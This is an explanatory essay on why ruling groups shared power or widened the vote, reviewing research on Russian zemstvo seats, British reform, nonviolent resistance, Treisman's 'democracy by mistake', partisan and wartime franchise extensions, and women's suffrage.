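Something similar happened in Russia. When Tsar Alexander II created the *zemstvo* assemblies in 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, a committee in St Petersburg fixed how many seats in each district would go to rural landowners, urban property owners and peasant communities. Peasants received 40.5 percent of the seats overall, but their share varied widely, and they had a majority in only eight of the 365 districts that Dower and colleagues studied.

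The study measures unrest by the proportion of years from 1851 to 1863 in which a district had at least one recorded disturbance. This allows a more direct test than the European studies of the model's most distinctive prediction, that a frequent threat makes rulers less likely to share power. Aidt and Jensen, and Aidt and Franck, examine whether rulers concede when a threat appears, while Dower and colleagues examine whether rulers who have decided to concede give less to a group that threatens them often.

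Peasants got fewer seats in districts with more unrest. In a plain regression, their share of seats was about one percentage point lower in a district at the 75th percentile of unrest than in one at the 25th. But the records of unrest are patchy, and random errors in a measure tend to make its effects look smaller. Dower and colleagues therefore predict unrest from the share of serfs in each district's population, since serfs rebelled more than other peasants. With this method, the same difference in unrest lowers the peasants' share from 48.3 percent to 38.5 percent. Predicting unrest from religious divisions instead gives a similar but much less certain estimate.

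The two estimates differ tenfold, which is a reason for caution. The larger one is right only if unrest was the only way serfdom affected the allocation of seats. Officials might have given former serfs fewer seats because they thought them less educated, or because serf districts had powerful landlords. Dower and colleagues find much the same result after allowing for the number of rural schools, and they argue that officials saw the peasantry as a single group. But they cannot check this directly, because no detailed record survives of how the State Council settled the final numbers.

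The district of Solikamsk, in the Urals, had a history of large peasant protests, and the authorities gave its few landowning nobles more assembly seats than there were nobles. Two districts of Kazan province had about as many eligible nobles as Solikamsk but little unrest, and there the authorities let peasants dominate the assembly.

The model does well so far, but it also makes a prediction about spending. In parts of European Russia without a *zemstvo*, peasants had no assembly seats from which to bargain, only the threat of revolt. If frequent unrest makes rulers keep paying, its effect on spending should be most favourable to peasants there. Dower and colleagues measure spending on the poor by the growth in rural schools between 1860 and 1880. They find that more unrest went with fewer new schools, and that this relationship was stronger where there was no *zemstvo*. Schools are only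 one kind of spending, and the districts without assemblies differed in other ways. Many, for example, were in western borderlands dominated by Polish nobles. Still, this is the only direct test of the model's central idea, that frequent unrest makes rulers keep their promise to spend on the poor, and the result contradicts it.

Dower and colleagues doubt the remaining explanation, that the tsar's officials were punishing rebellious peasants, though they call it tempting. The allocation of seats stayed the same until 1890, when peasants lost more seats, so they gained none by behaving well. And a government that wanted a reputation for toughness would hardly have created elected assemblies.

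They think it more likely that officials feared what rebels would do with a share of power. Freeing the serfs in 1861 had also been a concession, and it led to more unrest because the terms disappointed the people it was meant to satisfy. Petr Valuev, the interior minister who oversaw the plans, wanted to keep "communists and men of low morality" out of the assemblies. The central government may also have been giving landowners a reason to keep order. It paid for most of the troops who put down revolts, so local nobles had little incentive to prevent revolts, and more control over the district may have given them one.

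The Russian data can't show whether rulers were afraid of rebels or punishing them, because both would produce the same seat numbers. The difference matters for what an excluded group should do. If rulers punish unrest, a group can improve its terms by staying quiet. If they fear that a share of power will strengthen a group that has already shown it can organise, promises of good behaviour won't help much, and the group needs some other way to reassure them.

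The threat of revolt may still have helped create the assemblies. Dower and colleagues quote a historian who called the "revolutionary situation in the country" the decisive reason for the reform. The tsar could have decided to share some power because he feared revolt across the empire, but withheld it from particular districts where he thought revolt was a danger.

### Did the pressure have to be violent?

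Members of Parliament and then voters judged the same British reform bill within a few months, which allows a comparison of how riots and peaceful campaigning affected each group. Riots swayed the voters of 1831, but they seem to have had less effect on the members who had passed the bill by one vote that March. In an earlier draft of their election study, Aidt and Franck found that exposure to the Swing riots did not affect how members voted once they allowed for party and constituency, while meetings, demonstrations and petitions did. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), a later analysis of the same vote, also finds that peaceful agitation was important. It finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence too, though rural violence did not, and that some members backed the bill because their counties stood to gain seats.

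One plausible reason for the difference is that petitions and riots convey different information. An MP could learn from a petition what people wanted and how many of them wanted it. Voters who saw haystacks burning nearby could learn that the authorities might lose control, but not which law would restore it. The Swing riots may have helped reform only because a peaceful movement had already put a bill before Parliament.

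The best-known comparison of peaceful and violent methods covers campaigns with much larger demands than the vote. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53 percent of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They argue that this is mainly because far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed revolt. Large and varied crowds can withhold labour and taxes, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at them.

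Critics have mainly questioned how the campaigns were classified. A movement that lasts for years gets a single label, although its methods may change from month to month. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley argued in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that many campaigns classified as nonviolent involved rioting by unarmed crowds, including attacks on police stations. If they are right, the data show that mass movements do better than guerrilla armies, but not that mass movements do better without violence. The comparison may also be skewed by selection. People often take up arms because peaceful protest is hopeless where they live, so violent campaigns may fail more often because they face harsher governments. And a peaceful movement that the police break up in its first week may never grow large enough to be counted.

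Both methods have since succeeded less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded between 2010 and 2019, and only about 8 percent of violent ones. Chenoweth attributes this partly to governments learning to handle mass protest, and partly to recent movements drawing smaller crowds and relying more on street demonstrations than on strikes, which deprive rulers of something they need.

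These success rates don't measure how often threatened rulers share power. A campaign that drives a dictator into exile counts as a success, even though the dictator lost power rather than sharing it. A campaign that demands the ruler's removal but wins a partial say in government may count as a failure. The rates do show that an excluded group can have a great deal of leverage without weapons, provided enough people take part and the rulers depend on them.

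### What a threat can and cannot do

In every case where researchers can tell what members of the ruling group wanted, some already wanted reform. The Whig leaders had favoured a limited extension of the vote long before the Swing riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck note that their evidence concerns one of five points at which the bill could have failed, and that it does not explain why Grey's government had proposed the bill. They think Parliament would almost certainly have reformed itself eventually without the riots, "but not in 1832".

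There is less evidence that the threat of revolt drove later British reforms. Aidt and Franck's draft cites work by Berlinski and Dewan that finds the threat played a smaller role in the Act of 1867 than historians often assume. It also cites a study by Turner and Zhan, who found that share prices on the London stock market fell in response to the 1867 bill. If investors had believed the bill would prevent a revolution, prices should have risen. The fall is evidence against assuming that every reform after a riot prevented a revolution, though it is not decisive, since investors could have feared both a revolution and the taxes that new voters might demand.

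The best-supported conclusion is therefore that a sudden threat makes a concession more likely in the months that follow, especially when reformers in the ruling group have a proposal ready. The British and European evidence for this is fairly strong, and Aidt and colleagues report the same pattern in Africa. The evidence that a group gains more by being more threatening is much weaker. English labourers frightened the electorate and got no vote, and the Russian districts with the most restless peasants tended to get the fewest peasant seats. In both countries, the rulers used their concession to strengthen people they trusted more than the rebels.

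## How often did rulers mean to share power?

Most of the explanations so far, including Acemoglu and Robinson's, assume that rulers who shared power meant to. Treisman tested this assumption on every democratization he could identify between 1800 and 2015. He concluded that most of the rulers were trying to keep their power and lost some or all of it through their own errors.

### How Treisman coded the cases

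Political scientists disagree about what counts as a democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions. Some require a large move towards democracy within three years, while others require a country to meet a threshold, such as holding competitive elections in which at least half of all men can vote. Together they produced 316 episodes, but he dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform behind them. As he explains in the *Online Appendix to “Democracy by mistake”* (2020), one database counted Chile as democratizing in 1909 only because most men could by then read, which was a condition for voting. Each definition covered between 51 and 183 of the remaining 270 episodes, so he reports his results as ranges.

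Treisman wrote a summary of each episode, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, diaries, newspapers and other sources. He asked whether the evidence fit any of five reasons for democratizing on purpose: to commit the rich to redistribution and so prevent a revolution, to win votes for the ruling party, to motivate people to fight a war, to reduce patronage, or to settle a long, deadlocked conflict. He also asked whether the ruler had made any of ten kinds of mistake that helped bring about the change. He rated his confidence in each answer on a five-point scale and counted only answers rated "probably" or "very probably".

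Between 22 and 39 percent of cases fit at least one of the deliberate reasons, depending on the definition, with an average of 29 percent. At least one mistake contributed in 67 to 85 percent, with an average of 74 percent. Some cases fall into both groups because a ruler can make a mistake first and bargain afterwards. General Augusto Pinochet, the dictator of Chile, lost a referendum he had expected to win, then spent the following years negotiating protections for the army. Only 6 to 15 percent of cases fit a deliberate reason and involved no mistake.

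Settling a deadlock was the most common deliberate reason, at 16 percent on average, and none of the other four averaged more than 5 percent. Preventing revolution was one of those four, even though historians mention popular unrest before 75 to 84 percent of democratizations. Treisman explains most of this gap in a later essay for the magazine Asterisk. In almost half of the cases with unrest, the protesters overthrew the ruler, and the ruler's successors introduced the reforms. In more than a fifth, people were protesting about something other than redistribution, such as a military defeat or a rigged election.

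Denmark's new constitution of 1848 is one of Treisman's examples of a deliberate reform. King Frederick VII could learn from the overthrow of Louis-Philippe in France.

### What counts as a mistake

Treisman counts a ruler's choice as a mistake if another available option was more likely to get him what he wanted. If one option has a 20 percent chance of saving the regime and another has 10 percent, choosing the first is not a mistake, even though it will probably fail, but choosing the second is. A ruler who gives up power because he would rather lose office than cause bloodshed has not made a mistake either.

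Louis-Philippe conceded too little to opponents who were holding banquets to campaign for electoral reform. They wanted about 1 percent of the population to have the vote instead of 0.5 percent. When the government banned one of the banquets, crowds protested and troops shot dead several dozen people. Adolphe Thiers, whom the king had appointed to form a new government, begged him to add 50,000 to 100,000 voters. The king replied, "I cannot part with my majority." He soon had to flee to England in disguise.

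Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985, conceded too much. He wanted a more humane socialism under a revived Communist Party, with the country's borders unchanged. But his reforms set off conflicts that he could not control, and he lost both the party's rule and the country. In a 2011 interview, he listed five mistakes he had made in office. His colleagues had also made a mistake by choosing him, and a member of the party's ruling committee later wrote that "we realized what was happening far too late".

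| Type of mistake | Average share of democratizations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | Paraguay's General Stroessner reshuffled disloyal officers but left them in command of troops |
| Using violence that strengthens the opposition | 22% | Shootings of students and a professor in Bangladesh in 1990 set off nationwide protests |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | Pinochet called a vote on his own rule and lost |
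| Failing badly in domestic policy | 18% | Haiti's Jean-Claude Duvalier televised his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country |
| Failing badly in foreign policy | 17% | Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands, sure that Britain would not fight |
| Splitting civilian supporters | 15% | Kenya's President Moi passed over senior party figures for an untested successor |
| Refusing useful concessions | 13% | Louis-Philippe |
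| Failing to watch or repress opponents | 12% | Panama's President Remón let his guard down and was assassinated |
| Conceding too much | 10% | Gorbachev |
| Choosing a leader who undermines the regime | 8% | Spain's General Franco chose Juan Carlos as his heir |

A ruler who reasons perfectly from false beliefs can still make a mistake in this sense, so the category is very wide. In the earlier bargaining example, a ruling group with good reason to think its opponents would accept a harsh demand still ended up in a fight three times in ten. Treisman doesn't count gambles that were worth taking as mistakes, but he does count choices based on wrong information, and that demand could be described as either. Some of the mistakes he counts may therefore be the rational bargaining failures that Fearon describes. Treisman would keep rational models but wants them to take more account of how little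 rulers know.

The definition also depends on what the ruler wanted, which is often hard to establish. Gorbachev might have kept more of the old system by using more force. If he held back because he did not want bloodshed, that was a choice, whatever errors had led up to it.

### Is it only hindsight?

It is easy to find something a fallen ruler should have done differently, so Treisman counted a mistake only if the ruler could have avoided it without a different past. He illustrates this rule in his coding instructions with the First World War. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could easily have taken another route through Sarajevo in 1914, but the German and Austrian commanders could have understood each other better only if their education and years of earlier dealings had been different. The rule removed about 7 percent of the possible mistakes. When Treisman also left out mistakes made more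 than three years before the regime began to change, the average fell only from 74 to 71 percent.

A research assistant coded 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources without seeing Treisman's results. Both found democratization by mistake in 12 of the 14. They agreed less about which mistakes the rulers had made. The assistant saw a major failure of domestic policy in 50 percent of these cases, and Treisman in 14 percent. Treisman takes the difference as a sign that his coding was cautious. It could equally mean that people can find a policy failure in almost any government that has fallen.

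Some cases need little interpretation. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had a rally broadcast live, viewers across the country saw the crowd boo him, and he was dead within days. He could easily have waited to see how the rally went before televising it. In other cases Treisman relies on what advisers said at the time. This is weaker evidence, because frightened advisers recommend all kinds of things, and historians remember the one who turned out to be right. Thiers may have been wrong, since a concession during a riot might have looked like weakness. Treisman accepts that compromise might not have saved Louis-Philippe and argues only that an early one would have improved his chances.

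A larger problem is that the two kinds of explanation faced unequal tests. To fit the redistribution theory fully, a case needed mass protest, economic demands, wider political rights granted in response, and reforms that credibly committed the elite to redistribute and calmed the protests. To count as democratization by mistake, it needed only one of ten very different errors. The gap between 29 and 74 percent therefore exaggerates how much better mistakes explain the record. Treisman replies that half of all democratizations followed two or more errors, so a critic could reject one mistake in many of these cases without changing Treisman's classification.

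The five reasons for deliberately sharing power don't cover every deliberate decision either. Treisman classes an average of 23 percent of cases as deliberate because the ruler was still in office when the reforms were announced and had made no clear mistake. In about two thirds of those cases, the ruler had a reason to democratize other than the five, such as foreign occupation or international pressure.

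### What other case studies found

In the unpublished *Talking About a Revolution* (2012), David Art examined 16 Western democratizations in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries for signs that fear of revolution had prompted wider voting rights. According to Treisman, Art found significant evidence in only two cases and ambiguous evidence in three more. This is compatible with Aidt and Jensen's results, because if a revolution abroad raises the chance of reform in a given year from 3 to 5 percent, three in five of the reforms in such years would have happened anyway.

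Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, examined transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. They found that in 55 percent of the transitions in one database and 58 percent in another, poorer groups demanding redistribution had threatened the rulers' hold on power, and the rulers had given way because repression was becoming too hard to sustain. This pattern was common even in very unequal countries, where Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts repression instead.

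*Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) extended the work to 2008 and found the pattern in 42 of 79 transitions in one database (Treisman gives the total as 78) and 36 of 73 in the other. Even these figures are generous, because they include cases such as Armenia's 1991 transition, where protesters were mainly angry with neighbouring Azerbaijan over the territory of Nagorno-Karabakh. Without the cases that the researchers themselves marked as ambiguous, the share falls to just under a third in both databases. Some of the rulers in that third did not share power, because protesters drove them out.

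In the other transitions, elites led the change or foreign powers intervened. Across both databases, Haggard and colleagues count 18 transitions that the rulers began themselves, and 20 in which rulers respected constitutional limits or allowed elections under rules they had set. In another 15, rival elites removed the rulers first. Haggard and Kaufman think some rulers gave way without pressure from below because they expected to shape the new institutions and protect their own interests.

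These studies can explain the same event differently because they start at different points. In explaining Argentina's return to democracy in 1983, Haggard and colleagues stress the general strikes and the strength of the labour movement, while Treisman stresses Galtieri's decision to invade the Falklands in 1982. The accounts are compatible because the strikes had helped push the generals towards the invasion, and protests resumed after they lost the war. The generals did not set out to create a democracy in either account.

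In *Shock to the System*, Michael K. Miller (2021) examined 139 transitions to democracy since 1800 and found that more than nine in ten followed one of two routes. On the first, the transition came after a violent shock such as a coup, a civil war or defeat abroad. On the second, an established ruling party democratized through elections and later won power again under the new rules. Miller argues that rulers on both routes give up relatively little by accepting democracy, because after a shock their hold on power is already insecure, and a strong party can expect to return to office.

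Miller's findings suggest that few rulers shared power when they were secure and had no strong party. They are weaker evidence of what rulers intended. Treisman suggests that rulers' mistakes often cause the shocks, as when a dictator offends his officers and provokes a coup. A party's later victory also does not prove that its leaders expected to win when they agreed to compete.

### The rulers who are missing

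Haggard and Kaufman, Treisman, and Art all chose cases in which democratization had happened. This is a reasonable way to check whether a theory describes how it came about. It can't show whether mistakes make democratization more likely, because dictators who stay in power make mistakes too.

Suppose that a share *m* of all dictatorships make at least one such mistake over a comparable period. If 74 percent of democratizations follow a mistake, then democratization is

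(0.74 / *m*) ÷ (0.26 / (1 − *m*))

times as likely after a mistake as without one. If *m* is 30 percent, a mistake goes with a risk more than six times as high. If *m* is 74 percent, it makes no difference. If *m* is 90 percent, regimes that blunder are actually less likely to democratize than the few that don't. Treisman's data contain no estimate of *m*, and he says plainly that he makes no general causal claims.

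The same gap makes it risky to draw advice for rulers from these cases. Louis-Philippe fell after refusing to concede, and Gorbachev fell after conceding. To know which course is safer, we would also need to look at rulers who refused and survived, as some did in 1848. Treisman cites work by Kurt Weyland showing that Louis-Philippe's fall led crowds elsewhere to expect the same result, and that their rulers crushed them.

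Treisman's list also omits many acts of power sharing. It includes Britain in 1832, 1885 and 1918, but not the Reform Act of 1867, which met none of the eight definitions. Russia's local assemblies of 1864 are also missing. Przeworski's data, by contrast, include 348 extensions of the vote. Treisman leaves out definitions that require votes for women because he thinks women's suffrage probably had different causes. His percentages therefore describe large, fairly sudden changes of regime, and rulers who share power gradually may plan it more often. His results give this some support, since mistakes contributed to 59 percent of democratizations before 1927, when many countries were widening the vote in stages, and to 79 percent of those since 1963.

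### Mistakes and deeper causes

In Treisman's view, a mistake can set off a change that economic or social conditions have already made possible. In a poor country with few of the conditions for democracy, a dictator's mistake usually leads to another dictator. Where conditions could support either kind of government, the same mistake can lead to democracy.

Mistakes can act alongside economic development, inequality and other causes in the same case, so the 74 percent figure does not leave only 26 percent for those causes to explain. Mistakes may also explain when a regime fell better than why it fell at all. Autocrats have to manage the army, their rivals, the public and foreign powers for years, usually with poor information, and almost all of them will eventually make a serious mistake. If the underlying pressure for change is strong, avoiding one mistake may only delay the change until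 the next.

### Why a peaceful outcome is not proof of a plan

In Nicaragua, the left-wing Sandinista government held an election in 1990, lost it and handed over power. Haggard and colleagues class this as a transition that the rulers began themselves, but the Sandinistas had not planned to lose. The polls had given President Daniel Ortega a huge lead, and he was writing his acceptance speech when the voting stations closed.

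Pinochet's defeat also led to a peaceful transfer of power, although he seems not to have wanted one. Other members of the junta said that he demanded a state of emergency after losing the referendum. They blamed him for the crisis and refused, and the peaceful transfer depended on their refusal.

Treisman compares a dictator who steps down to a chess player who resigns when he sees he cannot avoid checkmate. Resigning may be the wisest move left, but we can't judge from it how well he played before. To credit a ruler with a plan, historians need evidence of what he expected before he knew the result. They have some for the British reform of 1884, which gave the vote to rural householders. Joseph Chamberlain, a colleague of Prime Minister William Gladstone, believed it would give their Liberal Party a majority at the next elections.

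## When did a ruling group gain by widening the vote?

Chamberlain expected rural voters to help his party, so he had a reason to support reform even if nobody was threatening to revolt. Ruling groups are seldom united. One party may want votes to help it beat another, and a government at war may want soldiers. Insiders who need something that outsiders can supply may gain from sharing power, even if the rest of the ruling group loses.

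### New voters as allies against a rival

Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, assume an elite split between landowners and industrialists, who disagree about a tax that would pay for railways, schools and other things that help industry. Landowners gain nothing from it and want no tax. Industrialists want a moderate tax, and industrial workers want a higher one. Farm workers benefit only indirectly, when factories hire workers away from farms and farm wages rise, so they want a lower tax than industrial workers, and perhaps none.

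Before each election, the party in office sets the income a worker needs to vote. Both parties then promise whatever the middle voter wants, so policy is the same whoever wins. A party gains from changing the electorate because this changes who the middle voter is.

Suppose a country has 8 landowners, 10 industrialists, 30 industrial workers and 52 farm workers who want no tax. If only the landowners and industrialists vote, the middle voter is one of the richest industrialists, who want a low tax. A liberal party that represents industrialists would give the vote to about 8 industrial workers to offset the landowners, making the typical industrialist the middle voter. It would not admit more workers, because they would push the tax higher than industrialists want.

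The landowners' conservative party would lose if only industrial workers gained the vote. But if everyone votes, 60 of the 100 voters want no tax. Farm workers earn the least, so any income requirement low enough to let them vote lets everyone vote. Conservatives therefore want either a tiny electorate or a universal one, while liberals want something in between.

Bismarck gave all men the vote in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the whole German Empire in 1871, expecting peasants loyal to the king and their landlords to outvote the liberals in the towns. In Denmark, by contrast, the Liberals took office in 1901, and their prime minister J. C. Christensen froze electoral reform when he suspected that it would not benefit his party.

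Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867 is a harder case. In 1866 a Liberal government with a majority tried and failed to pass a modest extension of the vote. It resigned, and the following year a minority Conservative government under Lord Derby and Benjamin Disraeli passed a much wider reform. Moser and Reeves point out in *Taking the leap* that there was no election in between, so both bills went before the same House of Commons. They find that party was the strongest influence on how members voted, but that it does not fully explain the result.

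Disraeli had worried that the Liberal bill, which would have added 200,000 to 400,000 voters, would "Americanise" the electorate, but his own Act added more than a million. According to ConservativeHome, a website aligned with the Conservative Party, the government accepted Liberal amendments with little struggle and lost control of its bill. Mass protests had frightened many observers in 1866, although the encyclopedia entry *Second Reform Act* holds that they never threatened the social order. Disraeli may simply have wanted his own party to settle the question, whatever the terms.

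Llavador and Oxoby count Britain in their favour because the Conservatives passed a broader reform in 1867 than the Liberals had wanted, but their model predicts neither that reform nor the next one in 1884. The 1867 Act mainly admitted workers in the towns, whom conservatives in the model have most reason to keep out. Farm labourers, the conservatives' supposed allies, did not get the vote until 1884, under a Liberal government.

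The Conservatives don't seem to have won the new voters' loyalty either. Until 1872, British voters declared their choice in public, and poll books recorded it. Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen (2019) used these books to follow individual voters and found that the working-class men who gained the vote in 1867 sided with the Liberals. Berlinski and Dewan (2011), in *The political consequences of franchise extension*, found no evidence that the wider franchise changed the Liberals' support, though it affected how keenly parties contested seats. The findings differ on whether the Liberals gained, but neither study shows that the Conservatives did.

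Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022) raise a broader objection in *Democratizing from Within*. They conclude that disputes over the vote followed inequality more than the division between land and industry. They used 300 parliamentary votes between 1830 and 1918 to estimate what share of men each MP wanted to enfranchise. From the 1840s to the 1910s, this share was more than 50 percentage points higher for Liberals than for otherwise similar Conservatives. In both parties, it was 10 to 20 points lower for MPs from constituencies with very unequal earnings than for those from constituencies with very equal earnings.

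Their method assumes that an MP wanted the same franchise for a whole career, so it cannot detect a tactical change of mind like the one in 1867. Their findings still make it hard to believe that British Conservatives generally preferred a wide electorate. Llavador and Oxoby support their model with the histories of 11 countries, which they classified themselves, and some of their classifications are debatable. For instance, they treat Sweden's Agrarian Party as liberal. Party advantage clearly influenced when politicians proposed reform, but outside Germany and a few similar cases there is little evidence that they chose new voters according to this particular economic division.

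### Public services instead of patronage

Members of an elite can gain from widening the vote even if it helps no party. Lizzeri and Persico argue that a small electorate encourages politicians to buy votes with jobs, contracts and other favours. As the electorate grows, the same favours reach a smaller share of voters, while clean water or paved streets benefit every voter.

They illustrate this with an election in which 100 people have 1 unit of money each, but only 50 of them can vote. The government can spend all the money on a public service worth 3 units to every person, or give the money to selected voters. One party announces its promise first, and the other responds.

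If only 50 of the 100 people can vote and the first party promises the service, the second can win about two thirds of the vote by offering 3.03 units each to 33 voters and nothing to the other 17. If all 100 can vote, the same 33 offers win only a third of the vote, so both parties promise the service.

| Group | Income when 50 people vote | Income when everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 33 favoured members of the elite | 3.03 | 3 |
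| 17 other members of the elite | 0 | 3 |
| 50 people outside the elite | 0 | 3 |

The favoured voters lose almost nothing from reform and the other 17 gain a lot, so a member of the elite who doesn't know which group he will be in should support reform.

This works only if the service is worth between 2 and 4 units to each person. Below 2, the elite would do better to divide the money among its own 50 members. Above 4, a party would not have enough money to offer half of the 50 voters more than the service is worth to them, so even the small electorate would get the service. In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, the voters who receive the most favours do lose from reform, and a majority of the elite supports it only once public services become valuable enough. If public services are worthless, the whole elite opposes reform, because newcomers would take a share of the same money.

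Lizzeri and Persico think that the growth of British cities made public services valuable enough for the ruling group to gain by widening the vote. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years. Cholera killed 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832, and epidemics that began in poor districts spread to rich ones. Yet many town governments were closed bodies that leased public land cheaply to their own members and spent public money on feasts.

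Some reformers made this argument themselves. In 1822 the Whig politician Lord John Russell compared how MPs had voted on projects he considered wasteful. MPs for boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported them 19 to 1, while MPs for places with more than 5,000 had opposed them 66 to 47. Three years after the 1832 Reform Act, Parliament replaced the closed town governments with councils chosen mainly by local taxpayers.

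Spending then changed in the way the theory predicts. Local government's share of all public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, water and roads. Spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. In 1834 Parliament made the bodies that ran poor relief less democratic by giving the wealthiest property owners up to six votes each. These changes to poor relief fit poorly with the view that reform was mainly a promise to redistribute money to the poor, though Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge that workers may have gained in other ways, such as the legal recognition of trade unions after 1867.

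It is harder to show that the elite extended the vote in order to get these services. Przeworski similarly notes that welfare spending rose after women gained the vote, but that this does not prove the men who supported suffrage wanted it to rise. Basu and colleagues think new voters demanded the spending once they had the vote. Russell's speech is better evidence of motive than the spending figures, but it shows only that ending patronage appealed to some leading reformers. A wider local electorate also did not always lead to more sewers. After a democratic reform in 1894, the affected towns spent less on public goods than towns that had democratized earlier.

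Lizzeri and Persico accept that the threat of revolution and the motive they describe may both have influenced Parliament. Their argument adds a reason for property owners to want reform even when they do not fear revolution.

### Votes for soldiers

A government that forces men to fight may find it hard to justify denying them the vote. It can also compensate them in other ways, such as pensions or higher taxes on the rich, but granting the vote costs the treasury nothing at the time. If rulers do grant the vote in return for military service, they are likely to do so most often when conscripts are risking their lives.

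Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, using data on countries around the world from 1817 to 2000. They looked only at years in which some men still lacked the vote, which left 1,371 observations, each covering one country in one year. Governments extended the vote to poorer men in 47 of them. The researchers estimated the chance of an extension in a given year, adjusting for income, urbanization, inequality and other differences.

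| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Neither conscription nor war made a clear difference on its own. Together they raised the chance to about one in eight.

Conscripts might instead win the vote because they have guns and could turn on the government. Ingesson and colleagues reason that this danger should be greatest just after a war, when the troops come home, and should lead to other democratic reforms too. They found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even after wars, and take this as evidence for a trade. The test is weaker than it sounds because transitions to democracy and extensions of the vote were largely different events. In the countries with suffrage records, only three transitions happened in the same year as an extension.

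Canada's government made this trade in 1917, when it needed conscripts for the First World War but conscription was unpopular. The Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including female nurses, Indigenous soldiers and soldiers under 21. Britain also introduced conscription during the war, and in 1918 it abolished the property requirement for male voters. Basu and colleagues find that previously reluctant MPs, mainly Conservatives, came to accept votes for all men because of the war.

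The German case is less clear. Ingesson and colleagues cite the introduction of votes for all men in 1871, straight after the Franco-Prussian War. But men in the North German Confederation had held the vote since 1867, and Llavador and Oxoby attribute that reform to Bismarck's hopes of winning peasant support. Prussia had fought Austria with a conscript army in 1866, so war could still have contributed. We can't tell from the dates alone which reason mattered more.

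Przeworski found that the size of a country's armed forces made no difference to extensions of the vote, and that extensions were no more likely during a war than in peacetime years well away from one. For some reforms, the years around a war did differ. Governments were less likely to lower the voting age before a war and much more likely to do so after it. These findings may be compatible with those of Ingesson and colleagues, who used Przeworski's suffrage records and found an effect only when conscription and war coincided, which a test of either one alone could miss. But with only 47 extensions, the estimate of 11.9 percent must depend on a small number of wartime cases. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to suffrage reform in Europe, which makes a real effect more plausible but does not establish its size.

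Even if rulers did make this trade, they would have less reason to repeat it if automation one day lets them fight without mass armies.

### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage is the best test of whether a ruling group will share power without a threat of revolution. *Men, Women, and the Ballot* (Braun and Kvasnicka, 2010) points out that women in the United States did not win the vote by force, nor did the expectation of imminent unrest lead men to grant it. Some British campaigners smashed windows and set fire to buildings before the First World War, but they had no prospect of overthrowing the state.

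Acemoglu and Robinson exclude women's suffrage from their theory, reasoning that it would redistribute little from rich to poor and that changing social values probably mattered more. Przeworski gives more weight to self-interest, arguing that parties supported or opposed votes for women largely according to which side they expected women to help.

Teele finds the same logic in the most common route to women's suffrage, in which countries first gave the vote to some men and admitted women later. Of the countries that adopted women's suffrage, 44 percent followed this route. Politicians supported the change when they faced serious competition and believed that women would, on average, vote for their party. Parties with a safe majority had little reason to take the risk, and those that expected women to favour their opponents had good reason to resist.

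Between the wars, France's lower house voted for women's suffrage several times, but the Senate blocked it. Many senators from the anticlerical Radical Party feared that women would vote as the Catholic Church wished. French women did not gain the vote until 1944.

Competition alone was not enough, because politicians could not easily tell how women would vote. In *Forging the Franchise*, a study of the United States, France and the United Kingdom, Teele argues that a broad suffrage movement helped solve this problem by giving politicians information about what women wanted and a network for mobilising them at elections. Suffragists, too, preferred to enfranchise women whose political views were close to their own.

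Lizzeri and Persico also note that US states with a smaller share of women tended to give them the vote earlier. They suggest that existing voters lose less when the group of newcomers is small. In 1918 Britain limited the number of new women voters by admitting only those over 30 who met a property requirement, although men no longer had to meet one. Ingesson and colleagues attribute the timing of this reform mainly to women's work in the war, but in their worldwide data, conscription and war did not predict reforms that gave the vote only to women.

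Women's suffrage therefore shows that a ruling group can widen the vote without a threat of revolution. But it is an easier case than votes for poor men, because women belonged to every class and admitting them did not obviously shift power from the rich to the poor. The evidence about motives is also uneven. Przeworski covers many countries but infers what parties expected from general patterns and selected statements, while Teele studied politicians and campaigners closely in three countries.

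Women who were excluded from voting had leverage because of the votes they might cast in the future. Like the working men enfranchised in 1867, they could not bind themselves to support the party that gave them the vote. A party that extended the vote to win support had to accept that the new voters might remove it from office.

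## What made it safe for rulers to concede?

Whether a ruling party risks losing office to new voters depends partly on what would happen to it afterwards. In *Polyarchy* (1971), a study of when governments allow organised opposition, Robert Dahl described this decision as a comparison of how much a government would be harmed by tolerating its opponents and by suppressing them. Opponents who are tolerated may win and replace the government, but suppressing them may harm it much more. The more the harm from suppression exceeds the harm from toleration, the more likely a government is to let its opponents compete.

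Strikes, riots and revolutions abroad make suppression look more dangerous to rulers. But rulers may also concede because toleration has become less dangerous, even if the opposition is no stronger than before. Suppose suppression would leave a ruling group worse off by 5, and losing office would leave it worse off by 10 through lost income, property and perhaps liberty. If the group sees an 80 percent chance of losing a free election, toleration would leave it worse off by 8 on average, so it will choose suppression. Three kinds of protection could lead it to choose toleration instead.

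| Protection | Chance of losing office | Cost of losing office | Average cost of toleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| A party that can win elections | 40% | 10 | 4 |
| A constitution that limits what the winners can do | 80% | 5 | 4 |
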